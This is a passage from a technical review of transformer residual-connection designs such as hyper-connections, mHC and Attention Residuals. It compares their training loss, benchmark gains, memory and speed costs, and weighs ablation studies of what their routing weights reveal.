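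Liu and colleagues keep the row and column sums at 1 but allow negative entries, as long as the matrix never increases the length of its input. With three or more streams, this permits mixing without loss. The matrix with rows (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) combines all three streams, leaves their average unchanged and rotates the differences between them without shrinking them. They build each matrix as a uniform average plus a second part that acts only on the differences, and they cap that part's stretching factors at 1. Products of such matrices obey the same limits, so with four streams the gain that Xie and colleagues measured could never exceed 2.

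*cmHC* keeps the doubly stochastic constraint and forces the streams to mix. It changes the entries of mHC-lite's permutation matrices so that, with four streams and the preferred setting of 0.97, every 1 becomes 0.97 and every 0 becomes 0.01. The new mixing matrix equals 0.96 times the original plus 0.04 times a uniform average, so each mixing step shrinks the differences between streams by at least 4%. Over 48 sublayers, mixing alone would leave at most 14% of an initial difference. A setting of 0.7 would leave almost none, and it performed worse than 0.97 when applied throughout the network.

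Blurring only the first two sublayers gave the best results, which is weak support for the idea that models need more mixing. With this change, the 48-sublayer model had a loss of 3.190 on one of the two datasets. A version with four streams and no mixing reached 3.191, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Identity hyper-connections remove the mixing by fixing H_res as the identity matrix. Each earlier output then keeps the weight r_l · w_i, regardless of the layers in between. According to *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this performs about as well as mHC with less overhead, and several recent language models use it, including one from Tencent. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) simplifies this further by computing the read and write weights for four consecutive sublayers together, from the streams at the start of the group. For each group, the model then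 reads the full set of streams twice instead of eight times and writes it once instead of four times. It corrects each sublayer's input for the outputs produced since the group began.

An ablation by Xie and colleagues seems to contradict the success of identity mixing, but it gives no reason to expect that mixing helps in mHC. In unconstrained hyper-connections, learning only H_res lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning the read and write weights as well increased the improvement to just 0.027. They concluded that exchange between streams is critical. When only H_res was learned, however, every sublayer read the plain average of the streams and wrote its output to all of them with weight 1. If the streams start as copies and the rows of H_res sum to 1, they remain copies, and the network is a standard transformer. The gain of 0.022 must therefore have come from rows that didn't sum to 1,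 which let the model amplify or weaken older outputs. The doubly stochastic constraint in mHC rules this out.

Grouped hyper-connections (GHC) keep the mixing between streams at the identity and give sublayers more ways to read from and write to the streams. In the other versions, a sublayer compresses four streams into one input and sends scaled copies of one output back. GHC divides the attention heads or feed-forward neurons into groups, eight by default. Each group reads its own mixture of the streams, and each stream combines the groups' outputs with its own weights. Heads and neurons already compute independently of one another, so grouping them doesn't change the size of the main computation. Each group reads full-width vectors, which avoids the distortion that can arise when a design routes slices of a vector separately.

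This makes additional streams more useful. In a 430-million-parameter model, going from four to eight streams lowered the loss by only 0.003 with a single mixture per sublayer, but by 0.020 with eight groups.

GHC also allows negative read and write weights, whereas Xie and colleagues had required positive ones in mHC to prevent signals from cancelling. Negative weights improved the loss by 0.003 with one group and by 0.011 with eight. However, they can abruptly reverse the sign of the first sublayer's input during training. All streams are still copies of the embedding at that point, and normalisation removes changes in scale, so the read weights affect the input only through the sign of their sum. The input therefore changes sign when the sum crosses zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the loss until they kept the first sublayer's read weights constant.

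## Do these designs train better models, and at what cost?

In most published comparisons, AttnRes, hyper-connections and related designs reach a lower loss than a standard transformer of the same size, but they usually train slightly more slowly. The reductions range from about 0.02 to 0.2 nats. Loss falls so slowly with extra training that a standard model may need a quarter more computation to lower it by even 0.02 nats. The main exception is a replication study by Zhao and colleagues, in which AttnRes made models much worse, though they tested a version that differed from the original.

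### Loss at equal compute

For *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team trained models of five sizes. At each size, they trained a version with each of three designs: a standard residual stream, Block AttnRes (about eight blocks) and Full AttnRes. They added mHC-lite for reference. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward modules, so the sizes below count only the parameters that one token uses.

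| Parameters per token | Training tokens | Standard | Block AttnRes | Full AttnRes | mHC-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 39 billion | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241 million | 45 billion | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296 million | 62 billion | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436 million | 88 billion | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528 million | 119 billion | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

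The team chose the learning rate, batch size and other settings to suit the standard model and reused them for the other designs. This should favour the standard model, but it still had the highest loss at every size.

To express the difference as a saving, the team fitted a curve L = A × C^(−α) to each design, where L is the loss and C the training compute. The unit of compute is the PFLOP/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day. The standard model's curve has A = 1.891 and α = 0.057, and Block AttnRes has 1.870 and 0.058. At 5.6 PFLOP/s-days, the curves give losses of 1.714 and 1.692. To get down to 1.692 along its own curve, the standard model would need

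(1.714 / 1.692)^(1/0.057) ≈ 1.25

times as much compute. The exponent 1/0.057 is about 17.5, so small changes in loss have a large effect on the result. The measured losses at the largest size, 1.719 and 1.693, give a factor of 1.31 instead. The two curves have almost the same α, which means that the saving stayed roughly constant over the range tested. That range is narrow, though, with only about eight times as much compute at the top as at the bottom.

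The table is better evidence for the comparison with a standard transformer than for a ranking of the new designs. According to the paper, Full AttnRes outperforms mHC, but at 241 million parameters mHC-lite had the lower loss. Block AttnRes had a higher loss than mHC-lite at the three smallest sizes and a loss 0.001 lower at the two largest. The paper also describes the gap between Full and Block AttnRes as narrowing with scale, but the gaps show no clear trend. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 0.010, 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.001.

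All the designs in this study used the same network shapes, which may not suit them equally well. Separately, the Kimi Team held compute and parameters fixed and trained 25 shapes with and without AttnRes. AttnRes had the lower loss in all 25, by 0.019 to 0.063. The best standard model had a loss of 1.847, with a vector length about 60 times its number of layers. The best AttnRes model had a loss of 1.802 at a ratio of about 45, which makes it deeper and narrower. So the advantage is larger when each design uses the shape that suits it best. However, a deeper model responds more slowly because its layers run one after another.

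### A test with 48 billion parameters

The Kimi Team then trained two models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. One had a standard residual stream and the other had Block AttnRes. The AttnRes model had the lower validation loss throughout the first trillion tokens, and its lead grew near the end, when the learning rate was falling. It scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other, MMLU-Pro. The table shows some of these results.

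| Benchmark | Content | Standard | Block AttnRes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | Competition mathematics | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in many subjects | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 81.7 | 82.4 |
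| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The median gain across the 15 benchmarks is 1.2 points. The mean is 1.9, largely because of a 7.5-point gain on GPQA-Diamond. That gain is uncertain because the benchmark has only 198 questions, so it amounts to 15 more correct answers. At accuracies near 40%, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The HumanEval gain is five problems out of 164. The consistent direction of the results across benchmarks is better evidence than any single score.

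The Kimi Team notes that multi-step reasoning improved most and suggests that later layers benefit from retrieving and building on earlier results. The scores fit this idea only loosely. GSM8K also requires several steps of reasoning, but its score rose by 0.7 points, less than the 1.9-point gain on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall.

AttnRes also curbed the growth of outputs with depth. With Block AttnRes, outputs grow within a block and drop back at the start of the next, and gradients are more even across layers. But AttnRes also gave sublayers selective access, so the lower loss doesn't show that output growth was limiting the standard model.

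### Results from other teams

Yandex, the Russian technology company behind the Alice AI assistant, tested Block AttnRes in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, it lowered the loss by about 0.017, close to the Kimi Team's result. This is useful confirmation from a separate company, although Yandex's final model uses the same main attention design and optimiser as the Kimi Team's. Yandex found much larger benchmark gains, of 4.9 points on GSM8K and about 3 on MMLU-Pro, while the Kimi Team's large model gained 0.7 points on GSM8K and none on MMLU-Pro.

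Yandex also tested a change to its whole architecture in a larger run on 2 trillion tokens, and the average benchmark score rose from 66.95 to 68.61. The change included new attention modules, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of AttnRes.

In November 2026, Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections* presented a much larger number, with DeepCrossAttention reaching the same quality up to three times faster. The claim comes from the 2025 paper by Heddes and colleagues, who also put the increase in parameters at about 0.2%. This speedup is a best case, and it could correspond to only a modest difference in final loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a model that is slightly ahead may have reached the other model's final loss long before the end of the run.

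In the broadest comparison on equal terms, Xiao and colleagues trained LoomFormer, Full AttnRes, mHC, the original hyper-connections and MUDDFormer on the same text and with the same basic network, at 432 million, 778 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Every design improved on the standard transformer. LoomFormer did best and MUDDFormer second best. At the largest size, LoomFormer lowered the loss by 0.122, from 2.101 to 1.979, and MUDDFormer lowered it by 0.068.

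By their estimate, a standard transformer needs about 3.2 times the compute to match LoomFormer, and the other four designs need between 1.7 and 2.8 times. If the loss curves are roughly parallel, dividing the standard transformer's multiple by another design's gives the extra compute a standard transformer needs to match that design. It needs about 1.2 times the compute to match the weakest of the four and 1.9 times to match MUDDFormer, the strongest. AttnRes must lie between them, which is consistent with the Kimi Team's figure of 1.25.

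The ranking of the designs is less reliable than the improvement they share. MUDDFormer and LoomFormer, the two winners in this comparison, both come from the group that ran it. Similarly, the Kimi Team's own design, Full AttnRes, did best at four of five sizes in that team's comparison. This can happen without bias, since researchers know best how to set up their own method.

Xiao and colleagues also trained two larger models on 300 billion tokens and compared them with Pythia, an open series of standard transformers. The accuracies below are averages over ten benchmarks, with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

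| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.63 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 6.29 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 6.01 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| mHC, 2.8 billion | 6.24 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| LoomFormer, 2.8 billion | 6.02 | 59.9 | 61.6 |

The mHC model did slightly better than a standard model with more than twice as many parameters. This is particularly good evidence for mHC because it comes from a team promoting a rival design. Both gains may be inflated, though, because Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward modules of a layer in parallel, while the two new models run them in sequence. However, Xiao and colleagues report that this choice makes no difference to the quality of standard transformers.

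### A replication with the opposite result

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 published changes to the transformer under one fixed training recipe. Their main models were dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. These models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens, and the main measure was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

The researchers trained the standard model with three random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They treat any gain below about 0.5 points, which they call the noise floor, as indistinguishable from luck. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this threshold, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the order of the training data also changed between seeds.

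Most of the 19 changes brought no reliable benefit. Four of them give layers some form of access to earlier outputs:

| Design | Change in accuracy, in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Value residuals | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| DenseFormer | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Hyper-connections, simplified | −2.0 | −9.8 |
| AttnRes | −6.1 | −29.5 |

At 3 billion parameters, AttnRes again did worse, by 6.7 points, and training with the simplified hyper-connections broke down after about 18,000 steps. A drop of six points is too large to be noise, even allowing for any plausible error in the estimated noise floor.

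The hyper-connections result is weak evidence about the published design. Zhao and colleagues' version kept one ordinary stream and added a second holding a moving average of sublayer outputs. It did not mix the streams or let each sublayer read from them separately, because their shared code did not give access to a sublayer's input.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AttnRes may only benefit large mixture-of-experts models. But AttnRes lowered the loss in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, whose 1.4-billion-parameter models were also dense and were trained on 26 billion tokens with the same optimiser and a similar learning rate. Since the settings are so close, Zhao and colleagues' result is more likely due to how they implemented the method.

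The most conspicuous difference, the random starting values of the pseudo-queries, is unlikely on its own to have caused such a large drop in accuracy, because dividing the scores by √d largely cancels its effect at the start. The starting values have a standard deviation of 0.02 per entry, and a normalised key has length √d, which is about 45 for vectors of 2,048 entries. Without the division, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.02 × 45, or 0.9, enough to give some sources several times the weight of others. With it, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the weights differ from equal ones by only about 2%.

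Placement is a more plausible explanation. If Zhao and colleagues replaced only the residual connection after attention, the feed-forward sublayers kept their ordinary residual connections. With equal weights, the model would then average n sources after attention and add the next feed-forward output at full size, so that output would count n times as much as any other in the next layer's input. Unlike the original design, this one would not start out equivalent to a standard transformer. Zhao and colleagues' code also divides by √d, which is not in the original formula, although they say the two match line by line.

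The study therefore shows that a version with the same name and nearly the same formula as the original AttnRes can do serious harm, which matters to anyone adding the method to existing code. It leaves open whether the original fails in models of this size. A fair retest would start the pseudo-queries at zero, apply the method before both kinds of sublayer, and use several seeds.

The Kimi Team's mean gain of 1.9 points and the mHC model's gain of about 2.5 are roughly ten times the noise floor that Zhao and colleagues measured, although the noise floor will differ with the model and the benchmarks.

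Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be misleading. Replacing the softmax in ordinary attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. For AttnRes, the fall in accuracy was in line with the 13% rise in loss, so loss may be a better guide to accuracy when the residual path is changed. Yandex, however, reports that loss on held-out training text poorly predicted how models ranked on benchmarks.

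### Memory traffic, storage and speed

The new designs add little arithmetic, but they move more data. *Attention Residuals* puts mHC's memory traffic well above that of either version of AttnRes, again for 128 sublayers and in multiples of the vector length d:

| Design | Traffic per token and sublayer |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3d |
| Block AttnRes, eight blocks | 5.5d |
| Full AttnRes | 24d |
| mHC, four streams | 34d |

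The mHC figure is high because each step reads or writes all four streams. Computing the coefficients accounts for 4d, forming the sublayer's input 5d, distributing its output 5d, mixing the streams 8d, and adding the two results 12d. This assumes that the streams go back to main memory after every step. A program that combines several steps can avoid much of this memory traffic.

These figures exclude the other data that the attention and feed-forward modules read, such as their weights. Because of that other traffic, Block AttnRes can nearly double the residual traffic and slow the model only slightly. The Kimi Team measured less than 2% extra delay when running a model. In training, the overhead was negligible on a simple setup and below 4% when the layers were spread over several machines. At 4%, the 1.25-fold saving in compute becomes a 1.2-fold saving in time. For mHC with four streams,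 Xie and colleagues reported 6.7% extra training time.

LoomFormer has a larger gain but also slows the model more. It needs only 2.0% to 3.7% more arithmetic than a standard transformer, but it trains at 89% to 92% of the standard speed and runs at 84% to 92%, partly because it repeatedly moves its second store in and out of memory. In the 778-million-parameter model, the slower training reduces the 3.2-fold saving in compute to a saving of about 2.9-fold in training time.

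Storage becomes a problem when a model reads a long text, because it processes many tokens at once and has to keep all the block sums for each. The Kimi Team estimates that these sums take 15 GB for 128,000 tokens and eight blocks. Full AttnRes with 128 sublayers would need 16 times as much, about 240 GB. Splitting the tokens over eight processors reduces the 15 GB to 1.9 GB each, and also reading the text in pieces of 16,000 tokens reduces that to less than 0.3 GB.

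Full AttnRes can also increase the memory needed for training. Large runs typically keep only one vector per token for each layer and recompute the rest. Yandex found that a straightforward version of Full AttnRes has to keep three: the layer's input and the outputs of both sublayers. Saving at a better point reduced this to two. Block AttnRes needs only one, the same as a standard transformer, because the partial sum can serve as the saved vector.

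Finally, Block AttnRes requires more communication when a model's layers are spread over several machines. A standard transformer passes one vector per token from each machine to the next, but Block AttnRes must also pass on the finished block sums. Suppose a model is divided into eight blocks and spread over four machines, each holding four separate runs of layers, so that every token makes 15 transfers. By the formulas in *Attention Residuals*, sending all finished sums every time would mean about 60 vectors per token, compared with 15 in a standard transformer. The Kimi Team lowers this to about 27 by having each machine keep the sums it has already received. The machines can then send most of this data while they are computing.

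### Use in released models

Moonshot reports using AttnRes in its released model Kimi K3, as does Yandex in AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base, and DeepSeek reports using mHC in its V4 series. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses four-stream mHC. Citing Moonshot's report, he puts the overhead of AttnRes in K3 at about 4% in training and 2% in inference, so it did not grow noticeably between the 48-billion-parameter model and K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

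These releases show that the designs can train stably at very large scale and that several developers consider them worth the overhead. They don't show how much the designs improve the models. Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, that gain also reflects a new attention module, a sparser mixture-of-experts design and better data and training recipes. The largest published tests with a matched standard model still seem to be the Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter pair for AttnRes and DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter models for mHC.

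## Do routing weights show how a trained model works?

Routing weights show how a sublayer mixes earlier outputs into its input, but not how much the model depends on each of them. In a standard transformer, researchers have to infer such connections from experiments, while AttnRes computes them as numbers that anyone can record while the model runs. These numbers are harder to interpret than attention between tokens, because people know what the word "keys" means but not what the output of sublayer 18 contains. They can also be misleading, as in one trained model where the source with 60% of the weight before feed-forward sublayers mattered much less than a source with 23%.

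### What the learned weights look like

*Attention Residuals* shows the average weights in a 16-layer model. Sublayers generally give the most weight to the output just before them. The embedding keeps a noticeable weight at all depths, especially before attention. Feed-forward sublayers concentrate on the most recent outputs, while attention sublayers spread their weight more widely. A few layers, such as layer 4 in the full version and layers 15 and 16 in the block version, also give substantial weight to much earlier outputs. The block version otherwise shows the same patterns, with sharper weights.

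The contrast between attention and feed-forward sublayers supports the complaint that they need different mixtures of earlier outputs. But the weights are averages over many tokens, so they don't show how much a sublayer's mixture changes from one token to the next. Constant weights kept 59% of the gain in the Kimi Team's ablation, so differences that don't depend on the token may account for much of the pattern.

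Luo and Cai published their own implementation of the method in *Open Attention Residuals* (2025, though the year is probably an error, since the Kimi Team's report dates from March 2026). In their 100-million-parameter model with four blocks, many layers also gave the embedding significant weight, and some selectively weighted particular earlier blocks.

The patterns depend on how the model learned to use AttnRes. When Luo and Cai added it to pretrained Qwen3 models and trained them for another 10,000 steps, the weights ended up concentrated on the most recent layer. This lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's loss by only about 0.02 relative to ordinary continued training, whereas using AttnRes from the start lowered the loss of a model that size by 0.058. In some runs, Luo and Cai also added a learned bonus to the most recent source's score. Training increased the bonus, which moved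 the model back towards a standard residual stream.

Less is known about routing in very large models. Su multiplied Kimi K3's pseudo-queries by the learned scales of the key normalisation and examined the results. Each query effectively used about 603 of its 7,168 entries on average, by an entropy-based count. About 45% of the entries were exactly zero, nearly all because the products were too small for 32-bit arithmetic. K3 therefore scores its sources on a small part of each vector. These findings describe the model's parameters, not the routing weights that result on real text.

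### How concentrated is the routing?

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured the routing weights in an open AttnRes model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 16 passages of 128 tokens. The top source received 0.643 of the weight on average across the 56 sublayers, compared with 0.245 if all sources were weighted equally.

Most of the weight went to the current source (0.42), which the model is still adding to, and the embedding (0.26). Early sublayers mostly read the embedding, and middle sublayers mostly read the current source. Late sublayers relied more on particular blocks between the two. *DepthBench* similarly found that sublayers in the first block keep rereading the embedding.

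Even random scores would put the average top weight above the 0.245 that equal weights would give, because the top source can never get less than an equal share. The top weight also depends on the number of sources. Luo and colleagues call the top weight of about 0.2 in their model's deep layers nearly uniform, but those layers have more than 20 sources, so 0.2 is over four times an equal share.

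The effective number of sources allows a fairer comparison. At the final read of Su's half-billion-parameter models, it was 3.6 out of 9 with eight blocks and 19 out of 49 with every output separate, or about 40% of the available sources in both cases. So a strong preference for one source in a block model doesn't mean that Full AttnRes relies on just a few outputs.

Balasubramanian argues that concentration is a general effect of routing by content, and tested this by changing the current source's score in every sublayer. Lowering the score by 12 reduced that source's average weight to 0.001, but the top source's share rose slightly, to 0.677, as weight moved to the embedding and other sources.

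Part of that result comes from having fewer sources. Without the current source, each sublayer has one fewer, and those in the first block have only the embedding, so an equal share averages 0.370 instead of 0.245. The top source's share fell from 2.6 to 1.8 times an equal share, so the routing stayed concentrated, but less than before.

Raising the current source's score by 12 gave it 98.5% of the weight on average, with the other 1.5% going to the embedding. The top source averaged 99.8%, so the embedding must still have outscored the current source for some tokens in at least one sublayer. In those cases, without the added 12, the current source must get less than e^(−12), or about six millionths, of the embedding's weight. An average over 56 sublayers almost completely hides such an extreme difference.

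### Removing sources from a trained model

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested which sources a 0.6-billion-parameter Block AttnRes model needs by removing them and measuring the effect on a simple retrieval task. The model used Luo and Cai's code and had learned its routing from scratch.

Each of the 200 prompts lists two to four names with a value for each, such as a colour or a shape. The model then scores four possible answers for the value of one name. The wrong answers come from the same prompt where possible, so recognising which words appeared in the list isn't enough to identify the right one.

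Javadov sorted the sources into four groups: the embedding, the current source, the most recently completed block, and all older blocks. A completed block first becomes available in layer 5, and older blocks in layer 9.

The ablation sets the weights of one group to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to 1 again:

new α_i = m_i α_i / Σ m_j α_j

Here m_i is 0 for the sources in the group and 1 for all others. If a sublayer gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to three sources, removing the first raises the other two weights to 0.375 and 0.625. Javadov applied this to the whole model, to attention or feed-forward sublayers alone, and to the first nine, middle nine or last ten layers.

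For comparison, the same tests covered a standard Qwen3 model of the same size, run through the AttnRes code. Its pseudo-queries were all zero, and the code added 3 to the score of the current source. With S sources, that source therefore always gets a weight of

e^3 / (S − 1 + e^3)

and the others share the rest equally, whatever the text. This gives 0.953 for two sources, 0.742 for eight and 0.840 on average across the layers. The recorded average was also 0.840. The control thus has routing weights that look orderly but contain nothing learned. It behaved much like the original Qwen3 model, with logits that differed by about 0.21 on average.

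The table gives accuracy and the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. A fall of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less probable.

| Source removed | Trained AttnRes: accuracy | Fall in log-probability | Control: accuracy | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | | 56.0% | |
| Embedding | 23.5% | 7.25 | 55.5% | 0.00 |
| Current source | 32.5% | 4.17 | 30.5% | 8.24 |
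| Older blocks | 47.0% | 1.80 | 55.5% | 0.02 |
| Last completed block | 54.5% | 0.08 | 56.5% | 0.00 |

The control depends only on its current source. The trained model depends on the embedding even more than on the current source, and it also uses older blocks. Removing the embedding makes the correct answer about 1,400 times less likely and reduces accuracy to chance.

These effects come from a few places in the network. Removing the embedding only before feed-forward sublayers degrades performance by 6.38, almost all of it from the first nine layers, while removing it only before attention degrades performance by just 0.13. The current source also matters mainly in the first nine layers, where removing it degrades performance by 2.32 before attention and 1.12 before feed-forward sublayers. Older blocks matter only before attention in the last ten layers, where removing them degrades performance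 by 1.73.

Javadov interprets this as a division of labour in which early feed-forward sublayers bring in information from the embedding, early attention uses the current state, and late attention occasionally reads much older results. The middle layers could also read older blocks but showed no loss without them, so availability alone doesn't explain the role of those blocks in late layers. The first nine layers provide hardly any evidence on this point, because only the ninth has an older block to read.

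The early feed-forward sublayers may simply be fragile. In the control, the largest loss, 7.37, also comes from the feed-forward sublayers of the first nine layers, although the missing source there is the current one. In the first four layers, each sublayer has just two sources, so removing one leaves it with only the other. If a sublayer gave the embedding nearly all its weight, removing the embedding leaves it with an input it almost never used in training.

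That would also explain why removing the embedding does so much damage, if the extreme preference in Balasubramanian's data belongs to an early feed-forward sublayer. Removing the embedding from one sublayer at a time would test this. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would also help. If that loss rose just as sharply, the embedding would be necessary for the model to work at all, with no special role in retrieval.

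The last completed block influences some of the model's answers, although Javadov found no detectable role for it. Removing it changed the model's choice on 18 prompts (9%), compared with 0.5% in the control. These changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score, so the model did no worse on average without the block.

### Comparing weights with effects

Javadov also recorded the average weight of each group at the final token of correctly answered prompts. The equal-weights column follows from the number of sources in each layer.

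| Source | Weight before attention | Weight before feed-forward | With equal weights | Cost of removal before attention | Cost of removal before feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.228 | 0.245 | 0.13 | 6.38 |
| Current source | 0.338 | 0.603 | 0.245 | 2.44 | 1.25 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 0.083 | 0.335 | 1.89 | −0.19 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.174 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

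Before feed-forward sublayers, the current source gets more than twice as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding harms performance five times as much as removing the current source. Before attention, the older blocks get the most weight, but removing them does not have the largest effect. Javadov concludes that average weights can help researchers choose which connections to test, but that they need to intervene on those connections to find out which ones matter.

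Some of the mismatch comes from how the table summarises the weights. The older blocks' weights before attention add up to 0.368 mainly because there can be up to five of these blocks. Equal weights would give them a total of 0.335. The table also averages over all 28 layers, while the largest effects come from only a few.

The two measurements probably cover different tokens as well. The weights are for the final token, but the description of the ablation doesn't limit it to certain positions, so it presumably changes the routing at every token. To answer correctly, the model must first process the names and values earlier in the prompt. The embedding could be vital at those earlier tokens even if it has little weight at the final one.

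Even for a single sublayer and token, though, weight and effect can differ. Suppose the sublayer's input is h, and the source to remove is v with weight α. After the ablation, the input changes by

h_new − h = α/(1 − α) · (h − v)

The change depends on the weight, which sets the first factor, and on how v differs from the rest of the input. The sublayer then normalises its input, which removes any change in length and leaves only the change in direction.

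Take a sublayer whose other sources average (10, 0). This is therefore its input after the ablation in each of these invented cases:

| Source removed | Weight | Input before | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (5, 0.5) | 6° |
| (9, 1) | 0.5 | (9.5, 0.5) | 3° |
| (0, 40) | 0.1 | (9, 4) | 24° |

The first source has half the weight but is too small to have much effect, which can easily happen because the scores ignore size. The second source is large but redundant, because the other sources point in almost the same direction. The third has a small weight but a large effect, because it is large and points in a different direction.

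Neither Javadov nor Balasubramanian reports the lengths of the source vectors, so it is unknown how much of the mismatch they explain. Multiplying each weight by the length of its source vector would be a simple improvement on the weight alone, but it would still miss redundancy, which seems particularly important in this model.

### The sources may contain one another

In the original Block AttnRes, the current source contains only what the current block has added so far. The control suggests that in Luo and Cai's code, the current source contains the whole running total. When Javadov removed every other source, the control still scored 55.5%, and the log-probability of the correct answer fell by only 0.015. A standard transformer couldn't do this if it lost the results of all earlier blocks.

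The trained model runs on the same code, so its sources are probably running totals too. Luo and Cai also write that neighbouring sources in their full version differ "by only one small residual update", which is true of running totals but not of separate outputs.

This could explain why the model loses little when it can't read the last completed block's total separately, if the current source already includes that total plus a few newer outputs. For example, if a completed total of (4, 0) has weight 0.1 and a current total of (4, 1) has weight 0.9, their mixture is (4, 0.9). Removing the completed total changes the mixture to (4, 1), a turn of about 1°. If the sources were instead the separate outputs (4, 0) and (0, 1), with the same weights, the mixture would be (0.4, 0.9), and removing the first output would change it to (0, 1), a turn of 24°.

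Removing a completed block as a source could do more harm in the original design than in this model, because the other sources there don't automatically contain a copy of it. Javadov points out that the ablation tests whether the model relies on a connection and doesn't delete the information itself. When sources overlap this much, a connection can look useless because the model gets the same information from another source.

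Overlap also changes what concentrated routing means. With overlap, a sublayer that reads only the current running total still receives everything a standard transformer would give it, whereas in the original design, a sublayer that reads only the current block's partial sum gets nothing from earlier blocks.

### What the reader does with its input

A source can change a sublayer's input considerably and still not affect the model's answer. The sublayer's matrices may filter out the directions that changed, or its output may be irrelevant to the task. Later sublayers can also offset the change.

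The attention sublayers in the middle nine layers may be an example. Removing any one of the four groups of sources there had little effect, and the largest change, −0.12, was a slight improvement. The routing weights alone don't show that these sublayers matter so little for the task. The sublayers may still do useful work but be able to get the same information from the remaining sources.

The gradient offers a way to include the reader without running a separate ablation for each source. If g is the gradient of the loss at the sublayer's input, removing a source changes the loss by approximately

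α/(1 − α) · g · (h − v)

The same difference between source and input appears in Su's formula for how training adjusts the routing. One backward pass gives g for every sublayer, so researchers could quickly pick out the connections most worth testing. The approximation is poor for sources with very large weights, because removing them changes the input too much. For example, a weight of 0.9 makes the first factor 9. The estimate would be least reliable for connections with extreme weights, like the one to the embedding.

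### How far the evidence goes

The two June 2026 papers probably examined the same trained model. Javadov names Luo and Cai's code repository as the source, while Balasubramanian mentions only an open checkpoint, but both describe a Qwen3 variant with 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and eight blocks, trained from scratch. In Javadov's model, sublayers have from two to eight sources, with each count equally common. An equal share per source, averaged across those sublayers, is therefore 0.245, which is also the figure Balasubramanian gives.

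The measured weights are similar but not identical. Averaging Javadov's figures for attention and feed-forward sublayers gives 0.47 for the current source and 0.21 for the embedding, against 0.42 and 0.26 in the other paper. Different texts and token positions could easily account for the differences. Without a file name or other identifier, it isn't certain that both papers studied the same trained model, but they shouldn't count as evidence from two separate models. A second model with the same design might develop different routing.

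The code can give the current source an extra score, but Balasubramanian found that this score was exactly zero in the trained model. An adjustable score would be unlikely to end up at exactly zero after training, so the developers probably fixed it there, as they recommend. The overlap between sources is a more serious difference from the original design.

The model is also weak at the task, answering only 54% of prompts correctly, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. This is clearly better than guessing among the four answers, which would give 25%, or choosing at random from the values in the prompt, which would give about 36%. A model that retrieves values reliably might use its earlier layers differently.

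Javadov's control shows that orderly routing weights can exist without learning, but it doesn't isolate what learned routing contributes. The two models differ in all their parameters because one was trained with a standard residual stream and the other with AttnRes. Training an AttnRes model with its routing frozen would give a closer comparison. Javadov suggests this, as well as testing models that switched to AttnRes after pretraining.

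Researchers can now also run the ablation on much larger models that use the original design. According to Raschka, Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in November. K3 is more than 4,000 times as large as the model in these experiments. If removing a completed block from these larger models also has almost no effect, overlapping running totals can't explain that.

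## What do the parallel streams of a trained model carry?

The parallel streams of a trained hyper-connection model hold overlapping information, and some matter much more than others. Nobody has yet matched a stream with a particular kind of knowledge or skill. Small models send most of their signal through one stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by far the largest model examined, relies on about two of its four streams at a time, and its main stream changes with depth.

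The streams have no fixed roles at the start. They begin as identical copies of the embedding, and renumbering them along with their read, write and mixing weights would not change the model's output. So stream 2 in one model does not necessarily correspond to stream 2 in another.

### Removing two streams and restoring one

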